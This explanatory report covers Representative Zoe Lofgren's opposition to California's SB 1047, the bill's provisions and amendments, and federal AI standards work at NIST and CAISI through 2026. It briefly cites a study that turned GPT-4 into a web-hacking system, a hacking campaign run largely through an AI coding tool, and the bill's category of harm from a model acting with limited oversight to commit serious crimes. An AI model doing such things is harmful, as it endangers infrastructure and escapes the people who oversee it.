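# Representative Zoe Lofgren on AI regulation and California's SB 1047

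## Lofgren's role in Congress and what SB 1047 would have required

Zoe Lofgren is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley. She has served in the House for 31 years and has been the ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of its Committee on Science, Space, and Technology since 2023, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* (2026). Democrats won the House in November 2026, and Lofgren is seeking to chair the committee in the Congress that opens in January 2027.

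SB 1047 was a California state bill on the safety of the largest AI models, written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator. On 7 August 2024 Lofgren wrote to Wiener urging the legislature to put the bill aside for further study. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, and Lofgren praised the veto the same day in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

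### What the science committee controls

The House science committee writes the laws for federal research agencies, including the National Science Foundation, NASA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and voluntary technical standards. NIST does not license AI products or fine companies that ignore its AI guidance. The Committee on Energy and Commerce has jurisdiction over most regulation of commerce and consumer products.

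In a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) described the science committee as having legislative jurisdiction over AI. The committee does have jurisdiction over AI research, measurement and standards, but it has much less over rules for the companies that sell AI. For example, Lofgren's committee would handle a bill requiring NIST to design a test for dangerous models, but a bill fining companies that skipped the test would go largely to Energy and Commerce, where Anna Eshoo, then also a House Democrat from California, had a seat.

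The committee approved ten AI bills on 25 June 2026, according to *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2026). The list published with *Ranking Member Lofgren's Opening Statement at Full Committee Markup* (2026) includes an NSF AI Education Act, an AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act, a Data Infrastructure Energy Measurement and Standards Act, and a Protecting Consumers from Deceptive AI Act. The last of these shows that the committee's work on AI extends into consumer policy.

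Lofgren also has a smaller role on the House Judiciary Committee, as a member of the subcommittee that covers courts, intellectual property, AI and the internet.

Lofgren and Eshoo say they "helped to write" the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, the first AI statute they cite among their own work. The Act directed NIST to produce its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, which NIST published in January 2023. Neither the Act nor the framework requires a company to test a model before releasing it.

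The Act also defined AI in federal law as, roughly, a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions to pursue human-defined objectives. California's Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) reproduced this definition in its analysis of SB 1047. The bill itself used a looser definition, under which a system's objectives could be explicit or implicit and its autonomy could vary.

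### SB 1047 in early August 2024

Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1. When Lofgren first wrote about it, the current version was the 3 July text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

The bill's duties would have applied to developers of "covered models". Until 2027, a covered model was one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, if that computing would cost over $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The developer would estimate the cost. In its June analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used about a tenth of that computing power. By that estimate, the bill would have covered no existing model. The European Union's comparable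 threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, which adjusts its weights, the numerical parameters that help determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations also became a developer, because the result counted as a new covered model, and took on a developer's duties for it. Fine-tuning with fewer operations produced a "covered model derivative", which the original developer's safety plan had to account for. Unmodified copies and copies combined with other software were also derivatives.

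These rules mattered most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. (The bill and the 2024 letters call them "open source".) The developer of such a model does not control the derivatives that exist around the world.

The Assembly committee was unsure that 3 × 10²⁵ was the right threshold. It cited leaked figures suggesting that GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, whereas OpenAI reported that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, roughly 200,000 tokens. The bill therefore let a new state office reset both computing thresholds by regulation from 2027. The office could not change the $100 million figure, which would change only with inflation or a new law.

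**Critical harm.** The safety duties were about preventing "critical harm", which the bill limited to four kinds of event that a covered model or its derivative caused or enabled:

- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, with mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where the model gave precise instructions for the attack;
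- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

Under SB 1047, harm would not have counted if it came from information people could already get elsewhere. It also would not have counted if the model was one part of a larger piece of software and had not materially contributed to the danger.

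Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and tampering, build the means to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model or derivative posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It had to specify tests and acceptable results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to explain how the tests accounted for later modifications, such as a user fine-tuning the model or removing its safeguards. The developer then had to put senior staff in charge of compliance, send the state a copy of the protocol, and review it every year.

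Before releasing a finished model, the developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm, and add reasonable safeguards. The developer would also have had to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace the model's actions back to that model. The bill would have prohibited commercial or public use of a model that still posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

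Under SB 1047, developers would have decided whether to release a model, without needing state approval. The bill required them to certify compliance under penalty of perjury within 30 days of release. Each year after that, the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to sign a new certification. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as theft of a model's weights, that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. From 2028, the bill also required them to hire an outside auditor every year.

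In the final text of SB 1047, a "full shutdown" meant stopping the training run, the covered model if the developer controlled it, and every derivative the developer controlled. The July text had applied the condition of control only to derivatives. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run copies on machines the developer cannot reach. The duty did not extend to those copies, according to the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*.

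SB 1047 would also have regulated companies that rent out computing clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the 10²⁶-operation threshold in under twelve days. When a customer bought enough computing to train a covered model, the company would have had to record who the customer was and how it paid, assess whether it intended to train such a model, and be able to shut the work down.

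SB 1047 would have created a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. The Division would have reviewed certifications, issued safety guidance, published anonymised incident reports and advised the attorney general on possible violations. Fees from developers would have funded it.

The attorney general could sue over any breach of the act, and the state's labor commissioner could sue over breaches of its whistleblower provisions. For violations from 2026 onwards, a court could impose a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for repeat violations. For a model at the cost threshold, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The July text did not require harm for this penalty, so a developer could have owed it just for failing to write a protocol. A court could order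 a developer to modify, shut down or delete a model only if there was harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The state could also seek damages, including punitive damages.

Lofgren supported the bill's whistleblower protections and CalCompute. The protections would have barred developers and their contractors from silencing or punishing employees who took concerns to the attorney general or the labor commissioner. They would have applied to warnings about any AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small to fall under the rest of the act or the employer had broken no law. "Employee" included contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on dangerous capabilities. Developers would also have had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give each person who complained monthly updates.

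CalCompute was to be a public cloud computing cluster that would support research into the safe deployment of large models and widen access to computing. The state's Department of Technology would have hired consultants to create it, but only once a state budget provided the money.

### The amendments of 15 August 2024

Wiener accepted many changes as the bill left committee in the Assembly. Nathan Calvin described them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors.

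The central legal change replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". The July text specified only that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in tort law (the law of civil wrongs), is the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation. A court would therefore have judged how the developer had behaved rather than how much assurance its protocol gave. The amended bill listed four kinds of evidence to weigh, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

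The amendments also dropped the Frontier Model Division. They moved its three main tasks (updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors) to the existing Government Operations Agency. Developers would now file their compliance statements with the attorney general. The amendments kept the Board of Frontier Models and expanded it from five members to nine, adding seats for experts in weapons of mass destruction, infrastructure cybersecurity and AI safety.

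Enforcement became narrower. A developer would owe the percentage-based penalty only if its violation caused actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The bill no longer listed shutdown and deletion as remedies. A court could still issue an injunction, which under existing California law requires a threat of irreparable injury.

Several smaller changes affected what developers had to do and publish:

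| Subject | Text of 3 July | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 3 × 10²⁵ operations make someone a developer | The computing must also cost more than $10 million |
| Protocols and audit reports | Go to the Frontier Model Division | Developers publish redacted copies; the attorney general can demand the full ones |
| Compliance filings | Under penalty of perjury | Existing law on false filings applies |
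| Specific tests | Developer names them before training | Developer records them before release |
| Price lists | Developers and cloud providers must publish uniform prices | No requirement |
| CalCompute | Department of Technology | University of California, where possible |

LegiScan (2024), a legislation tracker, dates the amended text to 19 August and a further revision to 22 August. The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August and the Senate on 29 August. By then, the first annual audit had moved from 2028 to 2026, as the California Legislature's enrolled text (2024) shows.

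The enrolled text also tied the state more closely to federal work. It would have required California's safety guidance and audit rules to be consistent with guidance from NIST and from the AI Safety Institute, the NIST body that tested advanced models. Under a new one-sentence section, the act would not apply to the extent that federal law preempted, or overrode, it.

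## The August 2024 letters against SB 1047 and the answers to them

Lofgren wrote three letters about SB 1047 in under two weeks. In the first, sent to Wiener on 7 August, Lofgren (2024) wrote that the bill had moved faster than expected. Four days later, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) replied that he first learned of Lofgren's concerns from the letter. He also disputed that the bill had moved quickly, noting that its outline had been public since September 2023 and that it had passed four policy committees, a fiscal committee and a floor vote.

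The second letter went to Governor Newsom on 15 August and urged a veto, although the bill had not yet passed the legislature. Seven other California Democrats signed it with Lofgren: Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They admitted it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on a state bill, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. They sent it before the bill left committee with Wiener's amendments later that day, so their criticisms applied to the older text.

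On 19 August Lofgren and Eshoo wrote to Robert Rivas, the speaker of the Assembly, about the amended bill. They acknowledged that it was clearer and more flexible, but asked the legislature not to pass it. They repeated Lofgren's support for the whistleblower protections and CalCompute, but noted that CalCompute's funding was unclear. They also welcomed the new requirement that developers publish their safety protocols and audit reports.

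Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, answered the 15 August letter in *Setting the Record Straight*. In it, Sunny Gandhi, the group's vice president for political affairs, asked the signers to retract their opposition.

### Whether the science was ready

Lofgren first objected that standards, benchmarks and evaluations for AI safety were "significantly underdeveloped". Developers had no standard test for determining with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm, yet the bill based liability on that question. She added that the bill required firms to follow voluntary guidance from industry and NIST that did not yet exist.

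The final bill contained no such requirement. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) required a developer to "consider" industry best practices and applicable guidance from NIST and other bodies. Gandhi also made this point, but overstated NIST's progress by saying that it had released its guidance in July 2024. NIST had issued only a draft, as Wiener acknowledged.

Wiener's broader answer was that a legislature that waits for complete standards will never legislate. The largest developers had already promised the White House, and other governments at a summit in Seoul, to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in its comments on the bill that it had applied its own testing policy to two major product launches. It found the policy effective and the burden reasonable for any company able to train a covered model.

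Anthropic's experience shows that a large company could run such tests. It is weaker evidence that the results were reliable, which was Lofgren's concern, because Anthropic was assessing its own policy. The amendments partly addressed this concern. Under a reasonable-care standard, a developer that tested as carefully as its peers would have had a good defence even if the tests later proved wrong. But the bill still banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk", and developers and courts would have had to judge that risk with the immature tests Lofgren described.

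The 19 August letter cited further evidence of disagreement among researchers, but one citation does not help its case. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) had "debunked" a report of emergent capabilities in language models. The paper argued that apparently sudden jumps in ability often come from how researchers score a test, and that smoother scores show steady, predictable improvement. Predictable improvement would make dangerous capabilities easier to anticipate, which favours testing.

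### Hypothetical and demonstrated risks

Lofgren wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or harmful weapons from advanced models, whereas misinformation, discrimination, nonconsensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses were already real. For the first claim, she cited Kapoor and colleagues' *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which found existing research insufficient to establish how much risk open models add beyond older technology such as web search. That finding supports a claim that the evidence was limited, but it does not show that the risk was low.

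In August 2024, Wiener defended SB 1047 by citing press reports that national security experts thought models were approaching a dangerous level of skill in biology. One expert who had tested a model said such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" in a year. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expected models to be able to create novel pathogens soon. OpenAI, Anthropic and NIST had all named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as an area of concern. Gandhi, another supporter, went further and wrote that AI systems had already given practical help with acquiring biological weapons. Gandhi also cited a study in which researchers turned GPT-4 into a system with rudimentary web-hacking skills.

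Most of this was expert judgement and forecast. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), four professors who supported the bill, including the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, conceded that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but thought them probable and significant enough to justify testing. They predicted that omitting the bill's basic measures would look like a worse mistake within a year, once more capable models came out.

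In a joint letter, the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), eight business and policy groups argued against the bill on the grounds that nobody had yet misused the kind of model it covered to cause mass casualties. That was fair, but it did not answer supporters' argument, which was about what the next models would be able to do.

Developers' own assessments changed in 2025. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. In November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had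 used its coding tool to do most of the work in a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations.

These reports weaken Lofgren's argument considerably, although they came from companies assessing their own products and the hacking campaign was espionage, far short of a critical harm. In August 2024 a legislator could reasonably say that published studies had not shown a serious danger. A year later, two leading developers were restricting their own products because they could not rule it out. Events have supported Bengio and colleagues' prediction more than the suggestion that the risk was merely hypothetical.

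Lofgren's other complaint was that the bill ignored present harms. SB 1047 did ignore them, but the legislature was addressing some of them in other bills. Wiener explained that California usually considers such proposals one at a time, and listed nine other AI bills then pending, on subjects including deepfakes, election material, automated decisions and the labelling of AI-generated content. None of the nine dealt with environmental damage or job losses, two of the harms on Lofgren's list. Newsom signed 17 AI bills that year, according to a lawyer cited in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*.

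### Open-weight models and the "kill switch"

Many smaller companies build on models that larger ones have published. Lofgren argued that SB 1047 would end this practice because original developers would stop releasing their models' weights if they were liable for other people's misuse. The letter cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, which recommended monitoring open-weight models rather than restricting them at that point. The eight House Democrats told Newsom that it was "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do". Roll Call reported that Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, compared the bill to banning the production of raw materials because someone might make something dangerous from them.

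Lofgren also objected to a "kill switch" that would let a developer turn off its AI system at any time. She argued that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that could disappear. Wiener replied that the shutdown requirement did not apply to copies outside the developer's possession.

To see how the final text would have worked, suppose a company trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, at a computing cost of $150 million, and publishes the weights. A stranger downloads them and spends $50,000 on fine-tuning that removes the model's safeguards. The modified model then gives precise instructions for a cyberattack that does $600 million of damage to a power grid.

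The stranger would not have counted as a developer, because the fine-tuning cost less than $10 million. The safety duties would have fallen on the company alone, although other civil and criminal law would still have applied to the stranger. The company's duties divide as follows:

| Company's duty | Effect on the stranger's copy |
|---|---|
| Be able to shut the model down | None, because the company does not control the copy |
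| Protect the model from tampering | None after release, for the same reason |
| Before release, test for dangers that later modification could create | Applied in full |
| Before release, take reasonable care over safeguards against critical harm | Applied in full |
| Withhold the model if the risk is unreasonable | Applied in full |
| Re-evaluate safeguards, hire an auditor and file a compliance statement every year | Continued for the original model, but gave the company no power over the copy |

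To win a penalty, the attorney general would have had to prove that the company broke one of these duties and that the breach caused the harm. Careless testing might have been such a breach. If the company had tested for this kind of modification, found little danger and documented its work well, it would have had a strong defence. It could also have argued that its model made no real difference. Calvin gave the example of an attacker who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, in which case the company would not have been liable.

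If the attorney general proved a breach, the maximum penalty would have been $15 million, or $45 million for a repeat violation. The state could also have sought damages, which in this example might have been far larger.

Because of a gap in the drafting, a fine-tuned copy counted as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so the stranger's $50,000 version seems to fall outside the definition. The company would probably still have been exposed to liability, though a court would have had to decide. The bill also covered harms that the original model "materially enabled", and it required the company's protocol to address fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, with no minimum cost.

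Wiener described the shutdown duty correctly, and Lofgren did not. A developer could have switched off the copies it ran itself, but companies that sell access to a model over the internet can generally do that already, and an entrepreneur who wanted to avoid that risk could have used an open-weight model. Lofgren was partly right about liability. A stranger's misuse could have led to a case against the original developer, but only if the developer had broken a duty of its own, a condition her letter omitted.

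Gandhi answered the liability objection by noting that responsibility passed to anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. That does not address the example, and cheap modification is the more likely case, since a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. Gandhi also overstated the point for expensive modifications, because the original developer's protocol still had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another covered model.

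Lofgren's prediction that the bill would discourage developers from publishing weights was plausible. A company that releases a model's weights cannot withdraw them if it later discovers a danger, so the bill made open release legally riskier than selling access. Neither side estimated how strong the effect would be.

Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that a law covering only a few large firms would let those firms shape the rules to protect their own power. One large firm, Anthropic, did suggest several of the amendments made on 15 August, including dropping the proposed new agency, according to Government Technology. But those amendments mostly lightened the burden on developers and created no new obstacles for smaller competitors.

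### Whether companies would leave California

Lofgren warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in California. Her evidence was Meta's decision in July 2024 not to release in the European Union its advanced multimodal models, which handle images and other media as well as text.

Wiener answered that the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. A company could not have avoided it just by moving its headquarters to Texas. By the same reasoning, a company that kept one model out of California but sold other products there would still have had to comply. Wiener added that people had wrongly made the same prediction about the state's data privacy law. Gandhi quoted AnnaLee Saxenian, an expert on Silicon Valley at the University of California, Berkeley, who did not expect the region's advantages to disappear because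 of a small compliance burden.

The Meta example shows that a company will sometimes withhold a product from a large market because of the rules there, but Meta was not relocating. Wiener had the better argument about companies moving away. In their 19 August letter, Lofgren and Eshoo raised the harder problem that someone could publish a dangerous model in another state and Californians could download it. The bill would still have applied to most large American developers, since few could avoid doing business in California. It could have done little about a developer with no business there, such as a foreign laboratory.

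### Controlling physical materials instead

Lofgren and Eshoo instead proposed preventing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks through federal rules on the physical tools an attacker needs. An attacker can learn from a model how to make a virus but still has to obtain DNA and equipment. Wiener's reply predates this letter, and Gandhi's does not address the idea.

For biological weapons, the main proposal is gene synthesis screening, in which companies that make custom DNA check orders for dangerous sequences. Eshoo and Senator Edward Markey had proposed the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, credits as the first proposal for mandatory screening standards. Life scientists and AI developers with "a wide range of views" on AI policy also signed an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening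 and Recordkeeping*, asking legislators to make screening compulsory.

Congress had not done so by January 2026, when Americans for Responsible Innovation was still promoting a bill for the purpose. California then acted on one part of the problem, benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA without ordering it from a supplier. A state bill, AB 1864, barred manufacturers from making or selling these machines in California unless they followed a federal screening framework, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026). The California Legislature's *AB 1864* (2026) records that the governor approved the bill on 30 September 2026. Lofgren and Eshoo had favoured this kind of control, but they had wanted it from the federal government.

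Physical controls are useful as a second line of defence, but they are a poor reason to oppose SB 1047 as a whole. The bill's definition of critical harm also covered a cyberattack on a power grid and serious crimes committed by a model with little human oversight, and physical controls do nothing about either.

### The veto and SB 53

Lofgren praised Newsom's veto in a statement published by the House Science Committee Democrats. She said that any framework for AI risk should be "based on empirical data and fit for purpose", and that the issue belonged at the federal level.

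Newsom (2024) agreed with the first point. In his veto message, he described AI as a technology "still in its infancy" and asked for regulation based on evidence and science. The message and Lofgren's first letter both refer to guarding against "demonstrable risks to public safety". But Newsom's main objection, which Lofgren's letters had not pressed, was that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He argued that it could therefore miss smaller, specialised models that were just as dangerous, while imposing strict rules on large models doing basic tasks. He did not mention open-weight models or the shutdown duty.

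Newsom also rejected claims by some of the bill's opponents that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in regulating AI's national security risks. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act, a position closer to Wiener's than to Lofgren's.

Roll Call reported that critics including members of Congress "helped torpedo" the bill, but gave no evidence that the letters changed Newsom's mind. Google, Mozilla and many others had also opposed the bill, and Newsom did not cite the letters in his veto message.

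After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025. Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, to carry them out, and Newsom signed it that September. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)* called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model they release.

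A later law, SB 53, includes some form of all three parts of SB 1047 that Lofgren had praised. It requires public reporting, provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute once the state funds it, and protects whistleblowers, though only employees who work on serious safety risks. Lofgren's support for those parts in 2024 does not mean she endorsed SB 53.

SB 53 leaves out the provisions Lofgren had opposed most strongly. It has no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. It also has no compulsory audits, and its maximum civil penalty is $1 million. Developers have 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047, but only 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

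Under SB 53, the company in the example above would have to publish its framework and a summary of its risk assessment if its revenue was high enough. It could then release the weights even if the assessment found a serious danger, provided it followed its own framework and described the risk honestly. The $600 million attack would also fall below the law's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic property damage.

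## NIST, the AI Safety Institute and bills for federal AI standards

Lofgren wants the federal government, mainly NIST, to learn how to measure AI's risks before lawmakers impose safety duties like those in SB 1047. On 11 September 2024, while Newsom was still deciding whether to sign that bill, she told the House science committee that the science behind AI safety was "in its infancy" and that good governance depended on being able to "measure the risks and reliability of these systems". *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024) includes a transcript of the meeting.

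### What NIST does on AI

NIST's main document on AI risk is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. It divides an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (work out where a system could cause harm), measure and manage.

NIST also runs test beds, which compare AI systems under the same conditions. In July 2026 it launched one called AI Technology Evaluation, which provides exclusive data for grading models (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). Testing how well a model performs in a field is different from testing whether it could help someone build a weapon.

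The work closest to SB 1047 came from the AI Safety Institute, which NIST announced in November 2023. In July 2024 the institute published voluntary draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. It advised developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, protect the model from theft, and measure and control the risk of misuse before release. SB 1047 would have required much the same of anyone developing a covered model, and the attorney general could have enforced those requirements in court.

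### The institute from 2024 to 2026

In February 2024 Lofgren joined a bipartisan request for $10 million to establish the AI Safety Institute, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024). That September she co-sponsored the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497), which would have written the institute into law as the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI endorsed the bill, according to *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (House Science Committee, 2024).

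Lofgren supported the bill but had two complaints. She thought that changing the institute's name could create "new confusion domestically and internationally". She also thought that the bill provided far too little money: it authorised $10 million a year, and she said that the United Kingdom was putting ten times as much into its own institute. (An authorisation only permits spending. Congress has to appropriate the money separately.)

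Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chair at the time, replied that $10 million matched the institute's current appropriation and was double what NIST had spent that year on all its AI work. The committee approved the bill by voice vote, but the bill did not advance further before that Congress ended.

In early 2025 the Trump administration began cutting NIST's staff. On 11 March Lofgren and three other Democrats wrote to the agency's acting head to demand its reorganisation plan. They warned that China would fill any gap the United States left in international standard-setting. The letter listed AI among the technologies that depend on NIST's measurement research but did not mention the AI Safety Institute (House Science Committee Democrats, 2025). The same month Lofgren sponsored bills to pause layoffs at federal science agencies, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Committee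 Leaders Introduce Bills to Stop Trump & Musk’s Reckless Firings* (2025).

On 2 April, Lofgren and two other Democrats led a second letter, addressed to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and 19 more members joined them, according to Office of Rep. April McClain Delaney's *Reps. McClain Delaney; SST Ranking Member Lofgren; and Neguse Lead 19 Colleagues* (2025). They asked Lutnick to explain the dismissal of 70 probationary workers at NIST. The dismissals were part of a plan that Cybersecurity Dive said would cut about a fifth of the Commerce Department's workforce.

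In June 2025 the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", MeriTalk reported in *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. NIST's AI standards were voluntary, so they had never legally limited anyone.

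CAISI then lost two directors in four months. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

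In between, the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of AI models. On 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about the reported order (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August, Ro Khanna, who had signed the 2024 veto letter with Lofgren, raised the matter with Lutnick. Khanna was concerned that the center no longer published information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026).

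By late October the center had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which used President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". Former officials said in an Associated Press article, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the administration had also asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might soften or bury findings to suit the industry, while others thought that closer ties might bring the center more influence and money. The center still received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, so Lofgren's 2024 comparison has roughly held.

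This history is a serious problem for a policy of measuring first, which needs an agency that can publish unwelcome results. The administration silenced this agency without changing any law. SB 1047 would have required developers to do the testing themselves, regardless of who ran NIST.

### The markup of 25 June 2026

The science committee approved ten AI bills at its markup on 25 June, a meeting at which a committee amends bills and votes on them. Eight passed unanimously and two with a single vote against.

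The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would write the center into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The center was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so its initials, CAISI, would stay the same. The bill's new entry for the table of contents mistakenly used the old name.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which the committee adopted with some changes, would have the center evaluate American and foreign AI systems. The center would also set up a process for developers to volunteer their systems for testing, in classified settings if necessary, for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. It would help NIST's laboratories write voluntary testing standards and check whether companies were using them. The bill gives the center no power to make or enforce rules. The Republican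 summary, the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, presented this as a way of preserving NIST's "nonregulatory role".

The bill would let the director decide whether to publish an evaluation, so it would not by itself end the silence that began that month. Information from a company would stay confidential unless the company agreed to release it, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. Without such protection, companies might refuse to volunteer information. But if a developer told the center that its model could help design a pathogen, California probably could not use that disclosure to enforce SB 53, although it could still act on evidence from elsewhere.

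The bill authorises $20 million a year and would expire five years after enactment. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte of California, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Brian Babin, the Republican who now chairs the committee, also favoured more money, so Lofgren's 2024 complaint now had support from both parties. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit of 15 technical experts on special pay. The committee accepted Democratic amendments that would have the center work on standards for AI agents and track how far AI systems can do AI research on their own.

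Three of the other bills would give NIST further work on safety:

- **The AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333)** would have NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting failures and vulnerabilities in AI systems, with a national database. Lofgren compared it to NIST's existing database of security holes in software, but this one would cover safety problems too. The committee had considered a forerunner, the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, in September 2024, as Lofgren (2024) described in an opening statement.
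- **The READ AI Models Act (H.R. 6461)** would have NIST run a pilot programme to produce templates for documenting AI models. Lofgren's reason for supporting it was that developers' documentation varies so much that customers struggle to compare products.
- **The Workforce for AI Trust Act (H.R. 9334)** is Lofgren's own bill, with Lucas as a cosponsor. NIST would write a national framework of the tasks, knowledge and skills that AI jobs require, and the National Science Foundation would fund fellowships and training for people who build, evaluate and govern AI systems. The committee had approved an earlier version in 2024.

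These bills deal with several of the same subjects as SB 1047, but they leave the choice to the developer:

| Subject | SB 1047, final text | The committee's 2026 bills |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Developer must test before release | Developer may volunteer a system for testing |
| Safety incidents | Developer must report within 72 hours | Anyone may report a flaw to NIST's programme |
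| Documentation | Developer must publish a redacted safety protocol | Developer may use NIST's templates |
| Enforcement | Attorney general can sue | None against developers |

After the votes, Lofgren complained that Republicans had "struck down" several Democratic priorities and kept others out by putting whole bills at risk. The three subjects named in her office's statement were data centres, community colleges and young people's exposure to AI.

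The House Science Committee's record supports what Lofgren said about community colleges. The committee voted down an amendment by Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, to allow up to eight centres of AI excellence at community colleges and technical schools. In 2024, under Lucas, it had approved a version of the same education bill that created such centres.

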